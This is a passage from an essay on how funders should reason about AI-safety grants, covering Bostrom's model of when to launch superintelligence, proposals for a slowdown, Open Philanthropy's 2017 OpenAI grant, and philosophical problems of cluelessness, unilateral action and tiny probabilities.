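The next model adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk every year and people go on dying. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model in both cases, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best delay is also short when progress is very fast, since the work is soon done, and it is longest between these extremes.

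Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to change. Researchers can only study weaker systems now, but once the real one exists they can test it directly and use its help. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause after the system exists is about 9 months. If people could also choose how quickly to build it, they would build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could have.

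Bostrom summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The policy relies on a burst of safety progress at the end, and he chose its size. Without that burst, hurrying would save time but wouldn't make anyone safer.

Bostrom also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good, and lists 14 ways this could happen. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom is more comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on safety work, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the current lead at only a few months. A global treaty could last longer, but it might become a permanent ban or require oppressive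 enforcement. So two projects that slow AI down may have different chances of backfiring.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom's paper appalled the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and almost everything that present people want besides long and pleasant lives. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He also expects policymakers to remember only that they should hurry, while the paper's careful qualifications protect Bostrom.

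Readers on LessWrong made similar complaints when discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Oliver Habryka called the moral premise sociopathic and pointed out that it would have told every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on any faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that a person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible morality, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people in the distant future. Habryka agreed that voters and governments care less about future people than about present ones, but said that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and even a little concern for future people is enough to change the result.

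One reader rebuilt the model to find out how much. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay of 8 months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would sacrifice 10% of that for all future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for another 1,008. By then the risk would be about 6%. (The same reader found a mistake in one of Bostrom's tables, where a delay of 14.3 years should be 31.4. The paper's own formula gives 31.4 too.)

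This reader also tested the 97% limit with a different deal, a procedure that would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years. Under the simple model, this is worth the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, and anyone who cares about the future should prefer it because the survivors could have descendants. Most people would still find it monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model only shows when life expectancy rises, which doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. Other critics said that he had left out outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people controlling everyone else forever.

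Whatever one's moral views, the model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. For 8 billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year, or about 550,000 a day, more than three times the number Bostrom quotes. The actual rate is lower, about 0.78% a year, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. At that rate, the best delay in the 8-month example is about 11 years, or a little less because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

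### What the disagreement turns on

The same kind of calculation works for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Let *p* be the current risk from launching, *k* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *h* the yearly chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes, *kp*, is greater than the chance of losing a future that would have gone well, *h*(1 − *p*). The best time to launch is therefore when

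*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*).

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *k* is 0.105. For people who count only life expectancy, *h* is the yearly death rate, and the formula subtracts 1/1,400 from the numerator because they are still living while they wait. The table assumes an initial risk of 20%.

| What counts, and the yearly cost of waiting | Risk at launch, if it falls 10% a year | Delay, if it falls 10% a year | Delay, if it falls 1% a year |
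|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% die (Bostrom's model) | 18.6% | 8 months | none |
| People now alive, 0.78% die | 6.2% | 11 years | none |
| Humanity's survival, 1% risk from other causes | 8.7% | 8 years | none |
| Humanity's survival, 0.1% risk from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years | 79 years |

Caring about future generations doesn't always mean waiting longer. Someone who cares about them but thinks other dangers have a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year should launch after 8 years, sooner than someone who counts only people now alive and uses the real death rate. And if safety research is very slow, the recommendation in three of the four rows is to launch immediately. Two funders with the same moral view could therefore want opposite things because they disagree about how dangerous other threats are, or how much researchers can learn in a year.

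The table also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, which is where Bostrom's critics on the other side come in.

### The case for a slower decade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* describes a verified deal under which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly and reveal almost everything except their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview about the plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown.

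On Bostrom's view, a ten-year delay does real harm, because about 620 million people would die in that time at 170,000 deaths a day. If a superintelligence launched in 2030 would have saved all of them, the delay has to lower extinction risk by about 8 percentage points to save as many of the people now alive. That is demanding but not absurd for someone who thinks the risk is 20% or more. Someone who also counts future people would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

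Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both want the final stage to be slow. Bostrom would get there quickly because he expects the most useful safety work to happen once the real system exists. The AI Futures Project fears that without a deal, the final stage would be a race lasting about a year, with nobody able to stop. One LessWrong reader compared Bostrom's policy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. There is a good case for arriving early if developers can still slow down at the end, but if competition prevents that, speed only reduces the time people have to prepare.

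People who want to slow down AI also disagree about how to do it. *AI 2040* restricts improvements in algorithms more than the growth of computing power. One reader of the announcement preferred to let algorithms improve and heavily restrict the supply of chips. Another wanted to restrict the publication of new ideas, because researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. This reader put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if research continues as it has. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting publication would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks, but was open to it if there were political will. A grant to keep AI research open could therefore help one plan for slowing down and undermine another.

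Calls for restraint also came from inside the industry. Häggström had criticised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for insisting in an essay early in 2026 that companies had to push ahead. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Shortly before, NDTV had reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. These statements are evidence that the fear is widespread among people who build AI, but weaker evidence about what to fund. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and a company near the front of a race can gain from rules that keep every company in its current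 position.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

People dispute whether some safety grants help or harm safety. The best-known case is from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). In return, Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member were responsible for overseeing safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, classed the grant as work on the risks of advanced AI, though it acknowledged at the time that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art.

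Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the research the grant would fund. It disagreed with OpenAI about whether distributing AI widely would make the world safer, which was a reason to want influence over it. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Those connections gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI and made it harder for him to judge the grant impartially.

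Hoffman (2017) was sceptical of the grant within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't particularly need the money and that its real gain was a respected safety funder's public endorsement.

People still disagree about the grant. Critics believe that OpenAI sped up AI development and created excitement that drew others into a race, leaving less time to prepare. Karnofsky has since said that faster progress is bad, all else equal, but that OpenAI also did some good and set useful precedents. A defender of the grant, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, says that OpenAI would have managed without the money and that Karnofsky got the other leaders to spend time on safety, but concedes that it is hard to prove what difference one board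 member made.

This defence answers the charge that the money created OpenAI, but not Hoffman's objection, because an endorsement can attract staff, donors and goodwill even when the recipient has plenty of cash. The influence was also temporary. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and she left the board.

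Small changes in speed would matter a great deal. If the risk is 20% and each year of safety research cuts it by a tenth, one day of research removes almost 0.006 percentage points of risk. At Linch's rough prices for reducing existential risk, that is worth $58 million to $580 million, or about 2 to 19 times the whole $30 million grant. Nobody can measure a one-day difference in either direction. But if the endorsement brought superintelligence forward by a day, it did more harm than the grant money could normally have undone, and if Karnofsky's influence won an extra day of safety work, it did just as much good.

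A funder's forecasts also affect how dangerous it thinks speeding up AI is. Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI much too late and had put the risk of ruin too low. A funder that expects decades of safety research before the danger arrives will worry less about losing a few weeks of it. Yudkowsky published the claim partly to invite corrections, so it isn't a settled account of what the organisation believed in 2017.

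### When opposite possibilities cancel

Uncertainty about whether such a grant helps or harms justifies ignoring both possibilities only if they cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains when they do. Suppose that helping an elderly person across the road delays a driver by a few seconds, which changes when the driver's children are conceived, and therefore who they are. One of them might become a dictator. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally well-supported story in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks it is reasonable to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

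The evidence about the two routes to the shops in Balfour's example is symmetrical, so there is no reason for even the tiny difference in probability that his mugger would say always exists between two such stories.

The AI case has no such symmetry. Slowing a careful company gives researchers more time, but it also lets less careful companies catch up. These are different mechanisms with different evidence behind them, so they are very unlikely to be equally strong. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, meaning that there are real reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them.

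A funder in this position may be unable to justify any single value of *q*. Suppose the evidence supports any value from 0.45 to 0.6. The grant's net effect is then between −0.1*d* and +0.2*d*. This differs from a tie between two equal grants, where a small discount on one would settle the choice. Here, an extra benefit of 0.01*d* moves the range to between −0.09*d* and +0.21*d*, which still includes both harm and benefit.

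The funder could go ahead based on the midpoint of the range, but the decision would then depend on where the range happened to start and end. If the funder has other good proposals, it would be easier to fund one whose whole range is above zero.

The problem is worse because funders can't think of every possible outcome, a limitation known as unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine how people should make decisions when they know they have this limitation. In 2017, someone listing the possible results of a grant to OpenAI probably wouldn't have included some of its staff leaving to start Anthropic, which might have made AI safer or intensified the race. In a 2025 series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the consequences people have thought of are a poor guide to the ones they haven't. He concludes that impartial altruists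 can't say whether their attempts to improve the distant future do more good than harm.

If DiGiovanni is right, his argument applies to declining a grant as well as to making one, so it doesn't favour caution. But a funder can learn a lot from a pilot project in one laboratory, where unexpected results appear early, do little harm and can be reversed, and very little from an international campaign whose effects take 20 years to emerge.

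### When one funder can act alone

Disagreement about direction is especially dangerous when any one funder can go ahead without the others. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose that a project has a true value of −1, and that each funder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder will wrongly think the project is good 16% of the time. If five funders judge it independently and each is free to pay for it, the chance that at least one does is

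1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%.

With ten funders, the chance that at least one funds this bad project is 82%. The most optimistic funder makes the decision for everybody, even though none of them has been careless or selfish. If five funders agreed to go ahead only when a majority was in favour, the chance of funding the project would be 3%.

Giving each funder a veto leads to the opposite mistake. If the project has a true value of +1, each of the five will wrongly reject it 16% of the time, so there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. A majority vote, or an honest exchange of estimates, works better than either rule.

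In AI development, the unilateralist's curse mostly leads to more speed, because one confident company can launch a dangerous system, while a pause needs almost every leading company to take part. But a group can also act unilaterally by campaigning for a pause. If the campaign discredits the people asking for caution, it makes a pause harder to achieve for every other group that wants one, including those that thought the campaign came too early.

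The calculation assumes that the funders want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. They can't work out by majority vote whether to count people who don't exist yet. When the disagreement is moral, a bargain may work better than a vote.

### Donors who would offset each other

Suppose one donor plans to spend $1 million lobbying to speed AI up, and another plans to spend the same amount lobbying to slow it down. If the campaigns are equally effective, they will have no net effect. Both donors would do better to cancel them and spend the $2 million on something they both value, such as preventing pandemics. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes deals of this kind, in which each side can gain by its own standards without changing its mind.

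The campaigns don't need to be equally effective. Suppose $1 million of lobbying brings superintelligence forward by two days, and delaying it by two days takes $2 million. If both sides cancel this spending, the expected date stays the same and $3 million is free for other work.

Ord identified two kinds of trust that such a deal needs. Each donor has to believe that the other will keep the promise, and that the other would have paid for the campaign without a deal. The second is harder to check. Once people know they can win concessions by cancelling harmful projects, some will invent projects to cancel. Donors can reduce this danger by trading only with people who have funded the opposing cause for years.

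The deals would probably be small for AI. Companies that want to move quickly fund their own work and spend far more than any charity, so a donor who favours a pause has few philanthropic opponents to trade with. Moral trade is more promising between AI safety donors who fund rival plans, such as restricting chips and restricting algorithms.

### Projects that help on either view

Even safety testing, which seems useful whether AI should speed up or slow down, can increase the risk at launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests postpone the average launch from 1.5 years after the system exists to 3 years, and the risk falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, people launch sooner because the test results are encouraging, so the average launch moves from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both are improvements by Bostrom's measure, which values an early launch, but a funder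 who cares only about preventing extinction would consider the second a backfire.

The same thing can happen with research that makes AI systems safer. Suppose developers follow Bostrom's simple model and launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. A breakthrough that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% shortens their wait from about seven years to eight months, but the risk at launch is still 18.6%. Real developers don't follow such an exact rule, but a funder should still ask whether they would use a safety improvement to lower the risk or to launch sooner.

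Reliable ways to check what is happening inside a rival's data centre seem more likely to help both sides of this debate. The AI Futures Project needs them for its treaty. Bostrom needs them too, because he thinks the United States and China might agree to a short pause at the end, with inspectors confirming that their largest AI centres are idle. One risk is that the same tools could help a government enforce a pause that lasts too long.

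Reducing other dangers, for example by paying for vaccines, makes waiting safer, and a funder can do it without deciding whether AI should go faster or slower. In the table above, lowering the yearly risk from other catastrophes from 1% to 0.1% lets people who care about humanity's survival wait until the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9% instead of 8.7%. Better medicine also makes waiting safer for people now alive. When Bostrom assumes that death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause in the earlier scenario with a 50% starting risk lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3.

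## Whether tiny probabilities should count in full

A funder who is confident that a project would help if it had any effect still has to decide how much a very small chance of success is worth. Expected value sets no minimum probability, so a large enough promised payoff can justify handing money to a mugger who is almost certainly lying. Funders could stop applying the rule below some probability, but every way of doing so creates other problems.

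### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
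|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | 10% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Within an hour, the person accepts 50,000 of the devil's swaps, each of which looks like an excellent deal. The person then dies that night, as anyone could have predicted.

There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. That is fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny probability of a large enough good is better (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). The second is to refuse one of the swaps, turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that do this timid. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The exact numbers don't matter,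 because the devil could lower the chance by a millionth each time and make more offers.

Giving up transitivity causes problems for anyone who has to choose. If each ticket is better than the one before but the first is better than the last, the devil can charge a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first and start again. A funder with such preferences might find that every proposal is worse than some other one. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this answer, though they think it reasonable to take it more seriously after seeing the problems with the others.

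Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer a defence someone might give for refusing a swap, that even a slight drop in the chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. The raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose an engineer changes it so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller one by one life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory has to reject one of these changes, even though each makes 99% of wins save ten times as many people and the rest save only one fewer.

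### The case for fanaticism

The best argument for fanaticism involves people whom nobody on Earth can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain *n* happy lives with probability *p*, whatever a funder does. Project B has a tiny chance, *q*, of creating another *n* lives here. Project C would create *N* lives, a trillion times as many, and its chance of success is *p*, which is a trillion times greater than *q*. C is obviously better. But suppose that C would succeed in exactly the circumstances in which the distant lives exist, and count everybody:

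| | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| With project B | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| With project C | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

B now gives *n* lives with probability *p* + *q*, while C gives far more lives with the slightly lower probability *p*. Choosing C over B is the same as accepting one of the devil's swaps. Under a timid theory, some swap like this is not an improvement, so C is no better than B in that case because of what might exist in another galaxy.

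*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines separability, the principle behind this argument. Under separability, a project that is better than another remains better when the same distant events accompany both. Russell found that this principle leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

He considers a lottery, W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. W creates 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

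Russell then links X and Y with an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, the outcomes swap. Each still has a one-half chance of creating 1 life, a one-quarter chance of creating 3, and so on. But together X and Y always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so two copies of W would have to be better than a pair that always produces the same result.

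The contradiction requires a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes. A weaker principle, which covers only lotteries with finitely many, is consistent and still leads to fanaticism. But the natural reason to believe the weaker principle, that distant events shouldn't affect a choice here, also supports the full principle. The weaker principle may therefore not be enough for a funder, even though no grant works like W. Russell is unpersuaded by the argument and unsure whether fanaticism is true.

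Fanaticism also has trouble with such lotteries. If the prizes grow fast enough, a fanatic must consider the lottery better than any prize it offers. A fanatic with two independent tickets who played one would then want to trade the winnings, however large, for the other ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good at the start.

Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who are almost certain that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for an infinite payoff. If they were fanatics, they would probably keep looking forever, even as they grew surer that they would find nothing.

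When probabilities are tiny enough, supporters of expected value can't rely on their common argument that it gives the best results in the long run, when wins and losses average out. Kosonen (2022) shows why in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. In her story, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every 50 years. Heads creates an astronomical number of happy planets, and tails means 50 years of agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal and his descendants accept 20 million times, because the expected value is always excellent. But the chance that the coin will ever land heads is far less than one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

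### A ceiling on value

A funder can avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how much any outcome counts. Suppose no outcome can count for more than 100 billion lives. A chance of one in 10 quadrillion, which is what Pascal gave the mugger, is then worth at most

10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 0.00001 lives.

If utility has an upper limit, the mugger can't keep making the offer more attractive by naming a bigger prize. Kosonen notes that such a limit follows from the standard axioms behind expected utility, which many philosophers regard as requirements of rationality.

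But a ceiling affects ordinary gambles too. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life is very close to the limit. One coin toss offers 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Someone with this ceiling has to choose the first toss, giving up an even chance of a vastly longer life to avoid the risk of an extra second of misery.

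A ceiling on value can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was also wonderful, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records. If the records are accurate, the world is already near the ceiling and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if they are fake, helping people can add much more. So an act that helps a few people only if the records are fake could be better than one that helps everyone only if they are accurate, even though they almost certainly are accurate.

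Nobody knows where to put the limit, either. A limit of 100 billion lives defeats the mugger, but a limit of 10⁵⁰ lives would leave Bostrom's calculation about existential risk intact.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, is a more direct remedy. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. It fits how people live, since they don't usually plan their day around the chance of dying before evening.

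Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's and a 37-year-old man's chances of dying within a day. He thought nobody would worry about that difference. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen. That is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, so a one-in-a-million chance counts in full under Monton's threshold but not at all under Buffon's. Monton accepts that the choice is subjective, within reason.

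A funder who ignores probabilities below some threshold also has to choose the period over which to measure a risk. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Divided equally among the days of the century, that is 1 in 219,000 per day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. A funder who ignored each day's risk separately would therefore ignore a 1-in-6 chance of catastrophe over the century.

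Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version that avoids this problem by ranking all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change its place in the ranking. But the threshold still produces odd results. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is worth less than a chance just above it of creating one life, even if the two probabilities differ by less than a trillionth of a percent. The version is also hardly less fanatical, because if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure good.

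### Risk aversion

Many people would take a sure 49 units over an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits this choice by applying a function, *R*, to the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. A gamble that pays *V* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing is worth *R*(*p*) × *V*. With *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, an even chance of 100 is worth about 35.

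Risk aversion alone doesn't prevent Pascal's mugging. If it reduces the weight of a one-in-a-million chance to one in a billion, the mugger can make up for that by promising a thousand times as much.

For existential risk, it can lead to a much more alarming conclusion. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future gets when *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

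| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but risk aversion gives the miserable one almost five times as much weight. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes each of the other futures more likely in proportion. (Pettigrew writes one in ten thousand, but his calculations use 1 in 100,000.) By expected value, the donation adds about a billion happy years. With risk aversion, it is as bad as losing about nine million happy years, and a donation that hastened extinction would be better than doing nothing.

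Pettigrew thinks even people who aren't risk-averse may have to accept this, because someone who decides for others should give extra weight to the cautious among them. He compares it to leading eight roped climbers and turning back because three of them don't want to risk a fall. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with how longtermists measure value, but he takes no position himself.

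The result depends heavily on Pettigrew's guess about the probability of a billion years of misery. If that probability is ten times lower, preventing extinction is again the better choice. And if extinction is the worst possible outcome, risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing it. With a 1-in-6 risk of extinction and the same *R*, a reduction of one in a million counts for about 1.4 times as much as it would under expected value.

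### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Almost everyone agrees that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes making this the only requirement of rational choice, so that a person may choose any option that isn't dominated.

This seems far too permissive when each grant is considered alone. A 10% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths has twice the expected value of preventing 500 for sure, but it doesn't dominate, because the sure option has a better chance of preventing at least 500. Tarsney points out that this changes when people care about the total value in the world and don't know how well the rest of the world will go, because the safe grant then no longer guarantees any particular total.

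A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the value of everything else, measured in lives, follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Let *s* be its scale, a measure of how uncertain the funder is. A chance *p* of saving *V* lives then dominates saving a smaller number, *c*, for sure when

*p* × (1 − e^(−*V*/*s*)) > 1 − e^(−*c*/*s*).

If *V* and *c* are small compared with *s*, this is nearly the same as *pV* > *c*, so the funder has to follow expected value. But the left side of the original inequality can never exceed *p*, however large *V* is, so once *p* falls below about *c*/*s*, no prize is big enough to make the gamble obligatory.

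With a scale of 100,000 lives, the 10% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths scores 0.0095 and the safe grant scores 0.0050, so the 10% chance dominates. A one-in-a-million chance can't score more than 0.000001, so the funder may decline it. With a scale of a billion lives, the safe grant's score drops to 0.0000005, and a one-in-a-million chance dominates if it would save at least 693 million people. Tarsney proves for a much wider range of cases that background uncertainty restores the rankings given by expected value at moderate probabilities, but that dominance is harder to achieve when a gamble's advantage depends on a smaller chance of a larger payoff.

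This gives a principled reason to treat the mugger's offer as optional, without setting an arbitrary threshold. However, a funder deciding whether to accept the offer learns only that either choice is allowed. The funder's obligations also depend on the funder's uncertainty about matters unrelated to the grant.

Russell sets out an argument for fanaticism that Hayden Wilkinson built on that last feature. If fanaticism is false, some risky project is no better than a safe one when considered on its own, but dominates it once the funder is uncertain about an unrelated subject, such as life in the ancient Indus Valley. If the funder paid archaeologists to settle the question, the risky project would again be no better than the safe one, whatever they discovered. The funder would therefore prefer the risky project while knowing that any possible discovery would remove the preference. Wilkinson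 finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell shows that fanatics are in the same position. Offered two independent lotteries with fast-growing prizes, one slightly better than the other, a fanatic prefers the better one. But after learning its result, whatever it is, the fanatic would rather have the other lottery, still unplayed. The principle that Wilkinson uses against his opponents, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

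### Whether discounting undermines longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of what people do today are those on the far future. The usual case for it relies on small changes in the probability of extinction, so small-probability discounting looks like a serious threat. Kosonen examines three arguments that it undermines longtermism and rejects all of them. (Her funders included Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, which both supported work on existential risk.)

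According to the low-risks argument, existential catastrophes are so unlikely that people should ignore them. Kosonen replies that many estimates are far above any sensible threshold for ignoring a risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. A funder who used Condorcet's threshold would ignore only the last of these three risks.

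Even a very small risk of extinction can matter if the funder ignores only the best and worst possible outcomes. Kosonen argues that there is a reasonable chance of a future worse than extinction, full of human and animal suffering, and a reasonable chance of a better one. Extinction would then fall in the middle of the range, so any reduction in its probability would count, however small.

The small-future argument is that the enormous numbers in longtermist calculations come from unlikely events, such as people settling other planets. Without such events, there might be too few future people to outweigh people alive today. Kosonen tests this with a $10,000 donation, which would save about 2.5 lives if spent on malaria nets. She assumes humanity stays on Earth, with 11 billion people who each live 80 years.

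| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives if humanity lasts 87,000 years | One million years | One billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1,200 | 14,000 | 14 million |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.24 | 2.8 | 2,800 |
| Finding asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 4.2 |

Kosonen calculates that a donation to AI safety would do more good than one to malaria nets even if humanity could expect to last only 265 years. Her estimate of what AI safety spending achieves isn't especially generous, because it implies that reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $10 billion, ten times Linch's highest price. But the other two donations beat malaria nets only if humanity can expect to last much longer, about 900,000 years for pandemics and 600 million for asteroids. So her reply is a good defence of longtermism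 as a whole, but it doesn't justify every grant that longtermists like.

The no-difference argument is the hardest to answer. A catastrophe may be quite likely, but the chance that a $10,000 donation prevents it is tiny. Kosonen describes three possibilities: AI causes a catastrophe whatever the donor does, AI causes no catastrophe whatever the donor does, or the donation determines which happens. The third has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and a donor who ignores it should buy malaria nets instead. Under Monton's threshold, however, the AI and pandemic donations still count, and only the asteroid donation is excluded.

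Kosonen objects that there is no principled way to divide up the possibilities. The houseplant from the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working as planned, which just meets Buffon's threshold, but only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which falls below it. Dividing up the possibilities by how much value is at stake leads to a worse problem. Suppose a funder ignores anything with a probability of 2% or less and has to choose between two space programmes that cost the same.

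| Event | Probability | Humanity's lifespan with programme 1 | Humanity's lifespan with programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

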